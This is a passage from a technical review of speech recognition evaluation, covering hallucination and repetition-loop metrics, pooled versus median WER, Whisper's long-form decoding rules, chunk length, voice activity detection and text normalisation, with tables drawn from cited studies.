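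They looked for repetition by counting duplicated five-word sequences. If a model writes "we are pleased to report" ten times in a row, the 50 words contain 46 overlapping five-word sequences. Only five of these are distinct, so the other 41 count as duplicates. The table shows averages over the four test sets.

| Model | Duplicated five-word sequences | Insertions (%) | Substitutions (%) | Deletions (%) | WER (%) |
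|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 7,971 | 4.8 | 18.9 | 4.6 | 28.3 |
| Whisper tiny.en | 23,313 | 5.1 | 8.9 | 4.8 | 18.9 |
| Whisper large-v2 | 23,792 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 11.7 |
| Distil-Whisper large-v2 | 18,503 | 2.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 11.6 |

The two large Whisper models have almost the same WER but make different errors. The distilled model inserts fewer words and repeats fewer phrases, but substitutes more words. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that it hallucinates less. In their results, insertions fell by 1.2 points and substitutions rose by 1.4, so the distilled model's slightly lower WER also depends on its lower deletion rate, although they conclude that the drop in insertions outweighs the rise in substitutions.

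Neither measure is specific to hallucination. Operators on earnings calls use stock phrases, so even a perfect transcript contains many duplicates, and the paper doesn't report how many are in the reference transcripts. A model can also lower its duplicate count by transcribing badly. If wav2vec 2.0 misspells a repeated phrase differently each time, the repeats aren't counted as duplicates. That model has the fewest duplicates in the table but a higher insertion rate than either large Whisper model, so many of its insertions must be something other than loops.

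Another way to estimate the damage from loops is to remove repeated words and score the transcript again. *FiLM-Based Speaker Conditioning of a SpeechLLM for Pathological Speech Recognition* (2026) tried this with Voxtral-Mini on short recordings of people with speech disorders. For utterances of several words in one dataset, WER fell from 16.1% to 12.0%, so repetition accounted for about a quarter of the errors. In another dataset, WER rose slightly, from 6.75% to 6.87%, possibly because the cleanup also removed words that the speakers had actually repeated.

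The length of the longest deleted run is a better indicator of skipped passages than the deletion rate. An hour of speech at 150 words a minute contains 9,000 words, so a deletion rate of 5% means 450 missing words. The model could have dropped separate words such as "um" and "the" throughout the recording, with a longest run of a word or two, or it could have left out three minutes in one block, a run of 450 words.

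Automatic measures need checking against the judgments of people who have listened to the audio. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on the short segments of Earnings-22 and picked 3,611 from those on which the models disagreed most. Ten paid annotators marked any text that had no phonetic match in the audio. Two people labelled each segment, and a third settled disagreements. The annotators relied on the audio rather than the reference transcripts, which they often found to be wrong.

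WER and insertion rate were weak detectors of the hallucinations that the annotators had marked. Given one clip with a hallucination and one without, most such measures score the hallucinated clip as worse about 70% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some hallucinated clips had a WER of only 6.25%, or one wrong word in 16. The most common hallucinations were short and plausible, such as "you", "thank you" and "okay". On average, ten phrases made up 55% of each model's hallucinations.

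Language models are also unreliable at detecting hallucinations. Barański and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the reference transcripts and the output of Whisper large-v3. GPT-4o mini found 63% of the hallucinated clips, but only 30% of the clips it flagged contained a hallucination, so it flagged about twice as many clips as the annotators had.

### When one recording decides the score

Most papers report a pooled WER, which is the number of errors in the whole test set divided by the number of reference words. Suppose a test set has ten recordings of 1,000 words each, and a system has a WER of 6% on nine of them and 80% on the tenth. It makes 9 × 60 + 800 = 1,340 errors in 10,000 words, so its pooled WER is 13.4%. Its median WER across the recordings is 6%. The table compares this system with two others.

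| System | WER on ten equal recordings | Pooled WER | Median WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nine at 6%, one at 80% | 13.4% | 6% |
| B | All at 10% | 10% | 10% |
| C | Six at 6%, four at 80% | 35.6% | 6% |

B has a lower pooled WER than A, but A and C both have lower median WERs than B, even though C ruins four recordings in ten. Pooled WER doesn't distinguish errors spread evenly from errors concentrated in one place, and the median doesn't reflect failures until they affect about half the recordings.

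Averaging WER by recording gives a third result when the recordings differ in length. If A's bad recording were twice as long as the others, its pooled WER would rise to 19.5%, while the per-recording average would stay at 13.4%. *Murmur* averages by recording, whereas Xie and colleagues pool their error counts.

One recording has changed a system's rank in a real test. McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts*, tested six systems on ten hours of Earnings-22, accepting either of two human transcripts where the transcripts differed. NVIDIA's Canary-1B had the highest WER of the six, at 15.69%. Without one file, in which a large hallucination raised the WER to 80% or more, its overall WER was 6.71%. That would put it fourth, ahead of two other NVIDIA models at 9.6% and 9.8%, although their scores still include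 the file.

The hallucinated words probably didn't cause the whole nine-point difference. A method that accepts two transcripts should give a lower WER than either one alone, yet Canary's WER against one of them was lower, at 8.26%, even with the bad file included. McNamara and colleagues blame their alignment program, which takes shortcuts to save time and doesn't always find the alignment with the fewest errors. The long hallucination seems to have caused it to mark correct words as wrong, so a severe failure can distort the scoring as well as the transcript.

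In Earnings-21, the hardest call determines which of Rev's own systems ranks first. The ESPnet model leads the Kaldi model by 0.4 points overall, but without that call the Kaldi model was the most accurate of all seven systems tested. Kaldi also did better than ESPnet in six of the nine sectors. In industrial goods, which includes the hardest call, Kaldi's WER was 25.9% and ESPnet's was 16.8%. Kaldi was therefore the better choice for most of these calls, although ESPnet was more accurate on the hardest one.

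Xie and colleagues' results show how unstable such comparisons can be. They tried three ways of splitting recordings, which were fixed 30-second windows, cuts chosen by a neural network, and a hybrid method that splits at pauses but also aims to limit the length of each piece. With the hybrid method, the transcript of one talk looped and raised the overall WER from 15.7% to 43.4%. Fixed windows produced no loops and had the lowest WER. But in the competition's official results, fixed windows had the highest WER of the three, at 19.6% against 12.6% for the hybrid method. They also describe rules for removing repeated text from the output, which may explain part of the reversal.

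### How often models hallucinate, and what triggers it

Published hallucination rates are hard to compare because researchers count different things. Atwany and colleagues divide the number of examples that contain a hallucination by the total number of examples. *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) divides hallucinated tokens by reference tokens. If a 9,000-word call contains one invented ten-word sentence, the first method gives a rate of 100% for that call, and the second gives about 0.1%.

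Few studies have counted failures in whole recordings. In the Swiss German study, four of 16 conversations transcribed by Whisper contained at least one invented sentence, and the researchers found no pattern in when this happened. *Murmur* tested two models built on language models that transcribed each meeting in a single pass. Across 80 recordings averaging 34 minutes, VibeVoice-ASR failed on six because of repetition loops, and MOSS-Transcribe-Diarize failed on three. The 80 recordings include two versions of 16 English meetings, one recorded with headsets and one with a distant microphone. Whether a transcript looped also varied between runs, so a single run gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

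Loops can occur in audio of any length, but the damage depends on how the system divides the recording. A loop affects only one piece if the system transcribes 30-second pieces separately, but it can ruin the rest of the transcript if the system processes the whole recording in a single pass. Silence is another risk. According to Gandhi and colleagues, Whisper hallucinates most in long-form transcription, particularly when there are long silences between utterances.

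In 2023, Koenecke and colleagues ran a much larger study on short clips, sending 13,140 clips averaging ten seconds to OpenAI's Whisper service. The clips came from interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group. The researchers ran each clip twice, looked for cases where the two transcripts differed by several words and contained more text than the reference, and checked these by hand. They confirmed hallucinations in 187 clips, or 1.4%, and judged 38% of these harmful, for example because they added violence or a false diagnosis.

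That rate is low per clip but amounts to nearly five hallucinations per hour of audio. The method also misses any hallucination that is identical in both runs. However, the sample is unrepresentative because it includes speakers with aphasia, and pauses were a likely trigger. Hallucinations were more common for people whose recordings contained a larger share of time without speech.

HALAS allows a rough comparison with business calls. Its annotators found hallucinations in 21% to 44% of transcripts, depending on the model, but Barański and colleagues had chosen difficult clips and warn that these rates don't reflect ordinary use. Whisper large-v3 hallucinated in 858 of the clips, so it hallucinated in at least 1.5% of all 57,390 segments in Earnings-22. The true share may be higher because nobody labelled the rest. Loops were rare on these short clips, affecting 1.1% of the selected transcripts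 on average.

Atwany and colleagues investigated whether unfamiliar speech causes hallucinations. They used 20 models to transcribe 1,000 examples from each test set and had GPT-4o mini judge which transcripts contained hallucinations. Whisper large-v3's hallucination rate was 0.3% on LibriSpeech, 10.1% on meetings and 15.4% on US Supreme Court recordings. They also measured how much each dataset differed from LibriSpeech in a model's internal representations, and this difference had a correlation of 0.91 with the rise in hallucinations.

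A high WER did not always mean many hallucinations. Whisper's WER was about 19% on both the Supreme Court recordings and a set of medical consultations, but its hallucination rate on the consultations was only 4.5%. These rates depend on a judge that over-reported hallucinations in HALAS. The judge also gave HuBERT a hallucination rate of 29.5% on meetings. HuBERT is a CTC model whose errors are usually misspelled versions of the speech, so the judge may have counted some badly garbled words as hallucinations. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect poor transcription in general.

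Tests on audio without speech give much higher rates, since any text the model writes is a hallucination. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of such recordings. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.9% for the same model on a different set. The rate evidently depends heavily on which sounds are tested, and neither figure predicts how often Whisper invents text during an earnings call.

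Replacing Whisper's decoder with a large language model has not eliminated the problem. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR wrote text for 25.2% of files containing only noise. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* masked 30% of the audio in short clips. Loops made up 86% of the words that Whisper small inserted, 35% for Whisper large-v3 and under 2% for wav2vec 2.0. This pattern fits the view that decoders cause loops. Among the newer models, Qwen3-ASR stayed below 4%, but IBM's Granite models reached 49% to 57%. The paper attributes the difference to Granite's heavier compression of the audio, though the two families also differ in other ways.

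Language models can also add their own failures. In *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR*, Kuang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) collected cases in which models translated a phrase instead of transcribing it, obeyed a speaker who said "please translate", or deleted most of the speech. The researchers selected short utterances on which each model was already failing, so their data show that these errors occur but not how often.

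### How much a rare failure should count

One objection to pooled WER is that a single freak recording can outweigh hours of accurate transcription. The objection is strongest for loops, because a loop may continue until the program reaches a preset limit, and its contribution to WER then depends partly on that limit. A transcript with 5,000 repeated words is hardly less useful than one with 500, but it adds ten times as many errors.

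But people use transcripts of particular recordings, not averages. An analyst who needs one call and gets a ruined transcript isn't helped by good transcripts of nine other calls. Del Rio and colleagues kept their hardest call in the test, which fits this view.

Limiting the penalty for each failure without removing it can meet both concerns. Xie and colleagues multiply accuracy on the talks that didn't loop by the share of talks that didn't loop. For the method with two looping talks, this gives 84.2% × 19/21 = 76.2%. Each looping talk therefore counts as zero accuracy, however long the loop ran. *Murmur* similarly gives a looping VibeVoice-ASR transcript a WER of 100%. But for MOSS, it keeps and scores the words written before the loop, so the same kind of failure can raise one model's WER more than the other's.

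Publishing the WER of every recording, or at least the number of failures alongside the pooled and median scores, would let readers choose their own weighting. It would also show how little evidence a small test set provides. If one recording fails in a test set of ten, a 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from 0.3% to 45%.

The right weight for a failure also depends on whether a user would notice it. A long loop is obvious, and running the model again may fix it. A skipped passage leaves no trace in the text, and the sentence about a dead wife in the Swiss German interview looks like something the speaker might have said. Such a sentence adds about a dozen errors to a transcript of thousands of words, so it barely affects any of these averages.

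## How decoding settings change the score

Whoever runs a speech recognition model chooses how to search for the most probable text, where to cut the audio, and what to do when the output looks wrong. On long recordings, these decoding settings can change the WER more than switching models would. Whisper is the most useful example because OpenAI published both its rules for long recordings and a test of what each rule contributes.

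### Whisper's rules for long recordings

Whisper writes timestamps among the words, in steps of 20 milliseconds. In 2022, Radford and colleagues used these to move a 30-second window through a recording. Suppose a sentence begins 27.4 seconds into the window and continues past its end. OpenAI trained the model to write only a start time for such a sentence, so the program can begin the next window at 27.4 seconds and give the model the sentence from its beginning. The full procedure is:

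1. Take the next 30 seconds of audio. If the previous window went well, also give the model the text from that window.
2. Search for the most probable transcript with five beams, requiring the first timestamp to fall within the first second.
3. If the window seems to contain no speech, write nothing and go on to the next one.
4. If the transcript looks unreliable, transcribe the window again at a higher temperature, up to five times.
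5. Move the start of the window to the last timestamp and return to step 1.

The five beams are meant to prevent repetition loops. Beam search keeps five candidate transcripts open, so it can drop one that turns out badly. Radford and colleagues found that greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step, loops more often.

Two tests check whether a transcript is unreliable. The first fails a transcript if the average log probability of its tokens is below −1, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 37% per token. The second compresses the text with gzip and divides the original size by the compressed size. Repetitive text compresses well, so a ratio above 2.4 suggests that the model is stuck in a loop. The first test can miss loops because once a phrase has appeared several times, another repeat can become very probable.

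The temperature T sets how much randomness goes into choosing each token. If the model gives token i a score zᵢ, the program picks it with probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At temperature 0 the program always favours the most probable text. Each retry raises the temperature by 0.2, up to 1.0. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1. At 0.4 the program would pick the less likely one about once in 240 tries, and at 0.2 about once in 59,000. The first retry therefore changes little where one token is much more probable than the rest, and it may not break a loop made of such tokens.

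The rule for silence is meant to prevent invented text. Whisper has a special token for windows without speech, but the token's probability alone did not reliably identify them. The program therefore treats a window as silent only if that probability is above 0.6 and the average log probability of the text is below −1. The limit on the first timestamp is meant to keep the model from skipping the first few words of a window.

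### What each rule added

Radford and colleagues added the rules one at a time and measured the WER on seven long-form test sets. The table shows four of the sets and the average of all seven.

| Rules in use | Meanwhile | Rev16 | Earnings-21 | Earnings-22 | Average of seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding only | 5.16 | 11.7 | 10.7 | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| + five beams | 5.71 | 11.5 | 10.2 | 13.4 | 10.6 |
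| + retries at higher temperature | 5.71 | 11.5 | 10.2 | 13.4 | 10.6 |
| + silence rule | 4.61 | 11.4 | 10.1 | 13.2 | 10.2 |
| + previous text | 6.16 | 11.0 | 9.63 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| + limit on first timestamp | 5.26 | 11.5 | 9.73 | 12.6 | 10.0 |

Together the rules lowered the average from 11.0% to 10.0%. Earnings-22 improved by 1.4 points and Rev16 by only 0.2. On Meanwhile, the full set of rules did slightly worse than plain greedy decoding.

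Radford and colleagues call retries crucial for reliable transcription, yet adding them changed none of the seven reported scores. The test sets contain over 300 hours of audio, so at least one window probably needed a retry. One row may be an accidental copy of the other, but either way the table provides no evidence that retries help.

The researchers added each rule to the ones above it in the table, so its measured effect may also depend on those earlier rules. For example, the silence rule lowered the WER on Meanwhile by 1.1 points after beam search had raised it by 0.55. The researchers did not test the silence rule with greedy decoding, and that combination might have given a lower WER on Meanwhile than any in the table.

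Some of the smaller differences may also be due to chance, since retries are partly random. In the paper's main table of long-form results, Whisper large-v2 has a WER of 5.1% on Meanwhile rather than 5.26%, which is just below the greedy decoding score instead of just above it. The two tables differ by up to half a point on the other sets, but their averages are almost identical.

Decoding rules can change which model scores better, even on short clips. Switching from greedy decoding to beam search with retries improved Whisper large-v2 on 12 of 14 short-form test sets but made it worse on both versions of the AMI meetings. On the distant-microphone version, its WER rose from 36.4% to 39.9%, while that of the smaller medium model rose from 36.0% to 43.0%. The medium model went from slightly ahead of large-v2 to three points behind.

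### How previous text helps and spreads errors

Giving the model the previous window's text had the most mixed effect of all the rules. It lowered the WER from 10.1% to 9.63% on Earnings-21 and from 19.4% to 18.1% on the CORAAL interviews, but raised it from 4.61% to 6.16% on Meanwhile.

If an executive names a product in one window, the model can use the transcript of that window to spell the name in the next. The transcript can also help with a word that is hard to hear, because it shows what the speaker was talking about. OpenAI included the preceding text in half of Whisper's training examples, hoping that the model would learn to use it this way.

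In training, the preceding text came from existing transcripts, but when Whisper transcribes a new recording, it receives its own earlier output, including any errors. A misspelled name can persist from window to window, and a repeated phrase makes another repetition more likely. The program withholds the previous text if it came from a retry at a temperature above 0.5. But a fluent invented sentence that passed both tests on the first attempt still goes into the next window.

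Radford and colleagues do not explain the rise on Meanwhile. Its segments last only about a minute, so an error can spread through only a few windows. The set is also small. If it contains about 10,000 words, the increase amounts to roughly 155 errors, which one or two bad repetition loops could produce. Limiting the first timestamp then removed more than half of the increase, so skipped opening words may have been part of the problem.

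*InterView-C* (Schrottenbacher, Hammerla and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect in 27 German survey interviews recorded in virtual reality. Each speaker has a separate recording, with long silences while the other person talks. On the full recordings, Whisper large-v3 turbo, a faster version of large-v3, had a WER of 30.1% with previous text and 12.8% without it, so this setting accounted for more than half of the errors. Whisper often invents text during silence, and previous text can carry the invention into later windows.

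Together, the two studies suggest that no single setting suits every recording. Using previous text seems to help when people talk almost continuously, as on an earnings call, but can make the score much worse when most of the audio is silent.

### Transcribing windows in order or in parallel

Whisper's procedure is slow on a single recording because it must finish each window before starting the next. In 2023, Gandhi and colleagues compared this procedure, which they call sequential decoding, with chunked decoding, a form of the overlapping-window method that transcribes many pieces at once and joins neighbouring transcripts at the longest sequence of words they share. Chunked decoding passes no text between pieces, so errors can't spread that way. Gandhi and colleagues found greedy decoding reliable enough for this method.

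The table compares their results with those of Radford and colleagues for the same model. The last column shows Gandhi's distilled model.

| Test set | Whisper large-v2, sequential, all rules (Radford) | Whisper large-v2, sequential (Gandhi) | Whisper large-v2, chunked (Gandhi) | Distil-Whisper large-v2, chunked (Gandhi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meanwhile | 5.3 | 5.2 | 6.3 | 7.8 |
| Rev16 | 11.5 | 11.7 | 13.6 | 12.2 |
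| Earnings-21 | 9.7 | 10.7 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
| Earnings-22 | 12.6 | 14.0 | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| Average | 9.8 | 10.4 | 11.7 | 11.6 |
| Relative speed | – | 1 | 9.9 | 57.5 |

Chunked decoding made Whisper almost ten times as fast but raised its average WER by 1.3 points. The loss of accuracy is probably larger than that, because Gandhi's sequential baseline seems to lack the extra decoding rules. Its scores match Radford's scores for greedy decoding alone on all four sets and on the TED talks, after rounding. Compared with the full procedure, which includes those rules, chunked decoding raises WER by 1.9 points.

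In the first three columns, the same Whisper large-v2 weights have a WER of 9.7%, 10.7% or 11.8% on Earnings-21, depending on how researchers ran the model. Both teams normalised the text with Whisper's own rules before scoring, so text normalisation is unlikely to explain the gap.

With chunked decoding, the distilled model is 0.1 points ahead of the original. It would have been clearly behind with sequential decoding, according to figures in Gandhi and colleagues' documentation for a later version, distil-large-v3.

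| Model | Sequential, WER (%) | Chunked, WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| Distil-Whisper large-v3 | 10.8 | 10.9 |
| Distil-Whisper large-v2 | 15.6 | 11.6 |

The first two models swap places depending on the decoding method, though they are practically tied under chunked decoding. More importantly, the older distilled model is only 0.6 points behind Whisper large-v3 with chunked decoding but 5.6 points behind with sequential decoding, the standard method in the most popular Whisper programs. Anyone who read the 2023 paper and then installed the model in one of those programs would probably have found it much less accurate than expected. Gandhi and colleagues changed how they trained the next version specifically so that it would work with sequential decoding.

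The Hugging Face model page for *whisper large v3 turbo* recommends chunked decoding for a single long file when speed matters most. It lists sequential decoding as up to 0.5 points more accurate, but the table above shows a full point for Whisper large-v3. For a large batch of recordings, the page describes the two methods as similarly fast, because a computer can process windows from different files at the same time. The tenfold gain in speed therefore doesn't apply to every user.

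### Choosing the length of the pieces

Chunked decoding requires choosing a chunk length, and that choice alone can reverse the result of a comparison. Gandhi and colleagues tested five chunk lengths on the TED-LIUM validation set, a group of talks set aside for choosing settings.

| Model | 10-second pieces, WER (%) | 15-second | 20-second | 25-second | 30-second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 10.0 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
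| Distil-Whisper large-v2 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 7.4 |

Whisper leads by 2.6 points with 30-second pieces, and the distilled model leads by 2.3 points with 15-second pieces. This pattern matches their training, since OpenAI trained Whisper on 30-second pieces and the distilled model's training examples averaged 7.1 seconds. Its successor, distil-large-v3, works best with 25-second pieces, so the best length can change between versions of the same model.

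Other models need pieces of different lengths. *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (2025) describes an NVIDIA model that processes audio in pieces of 30 to 40 seconds with a one-second overlap. The program picks the length that leaves the least empty space in the last piece. This was more accurate and faster than what the paper calls sequential chunking, which cuts the audio every 30 seconds without overlap and processes the pieces one by one.

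That result doesn't contradict Gandhi's, because the two papers use "sequential" differently. Whisper's sequential method uses the model's timestamps to choose each cut, so it can avoid splitting a sentence, while NVIDIA's version cuts every 30 seconds. Processing pieces in parallel affects only the speed, so the gain in accuracy probably comes from the overlap and the slightly longer pieces.

For models that use a large language model as their decoder, the best length for each piece of audio can be several minutes. *Murmur* recommends this for meetings, but shorter pieces are enough if users don't need to know who is speaking. Models can still loop on pieces this long. In one test, 13 of 177 pieces lasting five and a half minutes looped with greedy decoding.

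### Voice activity detection

A program can use a voice activity detector, a small model that estimates which parts of the audio contain speech, to cut the recording at pauses instead of at fixed intervals. The program can also discard the silence so that the recogniser cannot output false text there.

On the German interviews, Schrottenbacher and colleagues measured a WER of 44.5% for Whisper large-v3 when it processed the full recordings with its own long-form method. WhisperX, which runs the same model on segments that a detector picks out, had a WER of 8.0%, the lowest of the nine systems tested. Two newer models that also received detected segments, Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR and NVIDIA's Canary, differed by only 1.1 points. The researchers conclude that the decoding strategy mattered more than the model.

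These recordings are an extreme case because they contain so little speech. A typical interviewee spoke about 420 words, perhaps three minutes of speech, in a session of about 22 minutes. Beck and colleagues' call-centre recordings, in which Whisper's WER rose fourfold with fixed cuts, also each held one side of a conversation. On the seven test sets of 2022, where people talk most of the time, Whisper's silence rule lowered the average WER by only 0.4 points.

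*WhisperAlign* (2026) reports a similar benefit on long Bengali recordings. Adding a detector and basic cleaning of the output lowered Whisper's WER from 67.5% to 41.9% before any further training. The paper attributes much of the original error to hallucinations during silence. The two changes were applied together, so the result doesn't show how much the detector contributed.

*Exploiting Music Source Separation for Automatic Lyrics Transcription with Whisper* (2025) used the same model and audio to compare two ways of cutting songs into segments, one based on Whisper's own timestamps and the other on the loudness of the singing. On one of its two song collections, the loudness-based cuts gave lower error rates for full mixes, vocals separated by software, and the original vocal tracks. The paper suggests that a cut in the middle of singing can trigger a hallucination.

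A detector can also remove real speech. *Beyond Word Error Rate* tested Whisper on whispered dictation, which lacks the vocal cord vibration of normal speech. The WER was 10.1% when a detector only chose where to cut the audio, and 51.4% when a detector discarded the audio it classified as silent. The test has only 16 whispered messages from one speaker, but the gap is large enough to leave little doubt that the detector did harm.

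When the same study ran Qwen3-ASR behind a detector, 32% of the whispered words were missing. Relaxing the detector's settings reduced this to 6%. Without that second test, a reader would probably have blamed the model for words that never reached it. Users of commercial services often can't run such a test, because the provider controls the detection. In Zoom's and AssemblyAI's services, the researchers could change only one related setting, which determines when a speaker has finished. After they relaxed it or switched it off, the services still left out 21% to 26% of whispered words.

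### Whether the rules were fitted to the test sets

If developers try many settings and keep the one with the lowest WER on the test set, that WER will usually be too low. Suppose ten settings each have a true WER of 10%, and their measured scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The lowest of the ten scores will average about 9.5%. In practice, developers test all the settings on the same recordings, so the scores tend to rise and fall together and the bias is usually smaller.

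Radford and colleagues do not name the recordings they used to choose Whisper's rules and thresholds. They report each rule's effect on the same seven sets that they use for their final comparison with other systems. They may have tuned the rules on those sets, though the paper does not establish this. They describe the rules as a workaround for the model's noisy predictions.

The possible bias is limited, since all the rules together improved the average by only one point. It also can't explain Whisper's lead over the best open competitor of 2022, NVIDIA's large CTC model. With greedy decoding alone, Whisper had a lower WER on all seven sets, though only barely on the TED talks. Its WER was 10.7% on Earnings-21, compared with 12.6% for NVIDIA's model, and 5.16% on Meanwhile, compared with 9.8%.

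The comparison with commercial services is less reliable. Radford and colleagues ran four of them at their default settings in September 2022, while Whisper used rules written specifically for long recordings. Where the scores are close, those rules could have determined which system ranked higher. Some of the services may also have been trained on the public test recordings, which would have given them an advantage.

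Gandhi and colleagues took a safer approach by choosing the piece length on the TED-LIUM validation talks, then testing the models on earnings calls, podcasts and television comedy. Settings chosen on rehearsed, single-speaker talks may not be ideal for a conference call, but that would make the reported scores too pessimistic.

### What a fair comparison should fix or disclose

Giving every model the same settings can still favor one of them. In Gandhi's test, the choice of a shared piece length would have decided which model won. Some settings also have no equivalent in other models. For instance, a CTC model doesn't condition on earlier text, so it can't use the text of the previous window as Whisper does.

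Comparing models at their best settings is more useful to someone choosing a system. In the same test, that comparison is 4.8% for Whisper against 4.2% for the distilled model. But it favors whichever model was tuned most, and developers usually know their own model best and spend more time on it than on its rivals. It would be fairer to tune every model on the same recordings, separate from the test set, with the same number of attempts, and then run each once on the test set. Researchers should also publish the score with default settings, because many users never change them.

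The Open ASR Leaderboard combines both approaches. Srivastav and colleagues use the same hardware and text normalisation for all models, but each open model has its own script. Contributors can submit scripts for new models, and the organisers run them before adding the results. The scripts are public, so anyone can check the settings and reproduce the results, but some models may have been tuned more carefully than others.

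Some models' long-form scores on the leaderboard are so close that their order could depend on the decoding settings in the scripts. In March 2026, NVIDIA's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 had an average WER of 10.7%, Whisper large-v3 turbo 11.0%, and both Whisper large-v3 and NVIDIA's Canary Qwen 11.2%. Switching between sequential and chunked decoding changed Whisper large-v3's WER by a full point in Gandhi's tests, twice the gap between the first and last of these models.

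Naming the algorithm is not enough for others to reproduce a score. The example code for sequential decoding in Gandhi and colleagues' documentation uses one beam instead of five and does not give the model the previous text. Its repetition threshold is 1.35 instead of 2.4 because it compresses the token IDs rather than the text. A paper that mentions only "Whisper's long-form algorithm" could mean this version or the one from 2022. Readers need the software version, the length and overlap of the audio pieces, the search method, the retry thresholds, and whether a detector discarded any audio. If the settings allow random retries, readers also need the spread of scores over several runs.

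## How cleaning the text before scoring changes the result

Two teams can run the same model with identical settings and publish different WERs because they clean the transcripts differently before scoring. If an executive says "sixty-eight million dollars" and the model writes "$68 million", the model has recognised every word. A program that compares the raw text still counts two errors in three words, a substitution ("$68" for "sixty-eight") and a deletion ("dollars"). Text normalisation applies the same rules to the reference and the hypothesis so that differences like this don't count as errors.

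### Why transcripts differ in format

According to *What is lost in Normalization?* (Manohar, Pillai and Sherly, 2024), most recognisers before Whisper learned from transcripts without capitals or punctuation, and their output had none either. Radford and colleagues instead trained Whisper on the raw text of internet transcripts, so that it would produce readable text without a separate formatting step. Its output can therefore contain digits, currency signs, abbreviations and punctuation.

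Reference transcripts differ in style between datasets. According to Srivastav and colleagues, LibriSpeech's transcripts have no capitals, punctuation or fillers, SPGISpeech's have capitals and punctuation, and those of Earnings-21 and Earnings-22 have both and also keep disfluencies. Without normalisation, a model's score depends partly on how closely its output matches the reference's style. *Too Good to Be True* (2026), a study that used recognisers to judge noise-reduction software, left punctuation in the scoring as a test. This made scores much worse for wav2vec 2.0 and QuartzNet, two CTC models that write no punctuation.

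### The Whisper normaliser, step by step

Radford and colleagues looked through cases where a harmless difference had raised Whisper's WER, wrote rules to remove such differences, and released the code. *mu-bench* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, calls it the de facto standard. For English, it has 12 steps:

1. Delete anything in square brackets.
2. Delete anything in round brackets.
3. Delete "hmm", "mm", "mhm", "mmm", "uh" and "um".
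4. Remove spaces before apostrophes, so "we 're" becomes "we're".
5. Expand contractions, so "we're" becomes "we are".
6. Remove commas between digits.
7. Remove full stops unless a digit follows.
8. Remove accents and most other symbols, but keep percent and currency signs for the next step.
9. Convert numbers and sums of money to digits.
10. Change British spellings to American ones.
11. Remove any remaining symbols that aren't part of a number.
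12. Reduce each run of spaces to a single space.

The code also converts everything to lower case before the first step, as shown in a version published by Hugging Face (copyright 2022). Some steps deal with oddities of particular datasets. Radford and colleagues found that normalisation reduced the WER by up to 50% on several datasets, usually because of a quirk such as the extra space in "we 're".

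Suppose an executive on an earnings call says the sentence in the first row below, and the model gets one word wrong, writing "preferred" for "deferred". The middle row uses the simpler rules that Radford and colleagues apply to most other languages. These rules mainly change capitals to lowercase and replace symbols with spaces.

| Rules | Reference | Hypothesis | Errors / words | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
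| None | Um, we've recognised sixty-eight million dollars of deferred revenue. | We have recognized $68 million of preferred revenue. | 6 / 9 | 67% |
| Basic | um we ve recognised sixty eight million dollars of deferred revenue | we have recognized 68 million of preferred revenue | 7 / 11 | 64% |
| English | we have recognized $68000000 of deferred revenue | we have recognized $68000000 of preferred revenue | 1 / 7 | 14% |

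The basic rules hardly help with this sentence, because most of its differences are in the filler, the contraction, the spelling and the sum of money. Step 3 of the English rules deletes "um", step 5 expands "we've", step 9 converts both versions of the sum to "$68000000", and step 10 changes "recognised" to "recognized", which leaves only the real error.

That error was one of nine words in the raw reference (11%) and is one of seven after normalisation (14%). Kacprzak and Fraś (2026) explain in *The Hidden Cost of Digits* that turning spoken numbers into digits shortens the reference, which gives every other error more weight.

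The English rules can also create errors. Kacprzak and Fraś give examples of correct transcripts that score badly:

| Reference | Normalised reference | Hypothesis | Normalised hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| It's twelve twenty-five. | it is 1225 | It's 12:25. | it is 12 25 |
| One hundred, two, one, one. | 10211 | 100, 2, 1, 1. | 100 2 one one |

In the second example, the rules remove the commas before converting the numbers, so four separate figures merge into one and the WER is 400%. In another of their examples, step 3 deletes "mm", the abbreviation for millimetres, as if it were a hesitation. The style of apostrophe can also matter. In a passage with curly apostrophes in the documentation for WhisperNormalizer, a Python package of the same rules, "it’s" becomes "it s" instead of "it is".

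Such cases seem to be uncommon in ordinary English text. Kacprzak and Fraś compared two official transcripts of the same European Parliament speeches, one with numbers written as words and the other mostly with digits. The WER between the transcripts was 0.98%, and it fell to 0.31% after Whisper's number rules were applied to both. Most of the remaining differences were in word spacing, such as "well being" and "wellbeing". However, Kacprzak and Fraś ran the number rules before removing punctuation, which avoids some of the problems in the table.

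### Whether the rules favour Whisper

Radford and colleagues warned that normalisation rules developed by inspecting Whisper's output might suit Whisper better than other models. To check, they also scored Whisper and other open models with a normaliser that the FairSpeech project had written independently. On most datasets, switching normalisers changed the scores of Whisper and the other models by similar amounts. On WSJ, CallHome and Switchboard, Whisper's normaliser gave significantly lower WERs than FairSpeech's, and Whisper benefited more than the other models.

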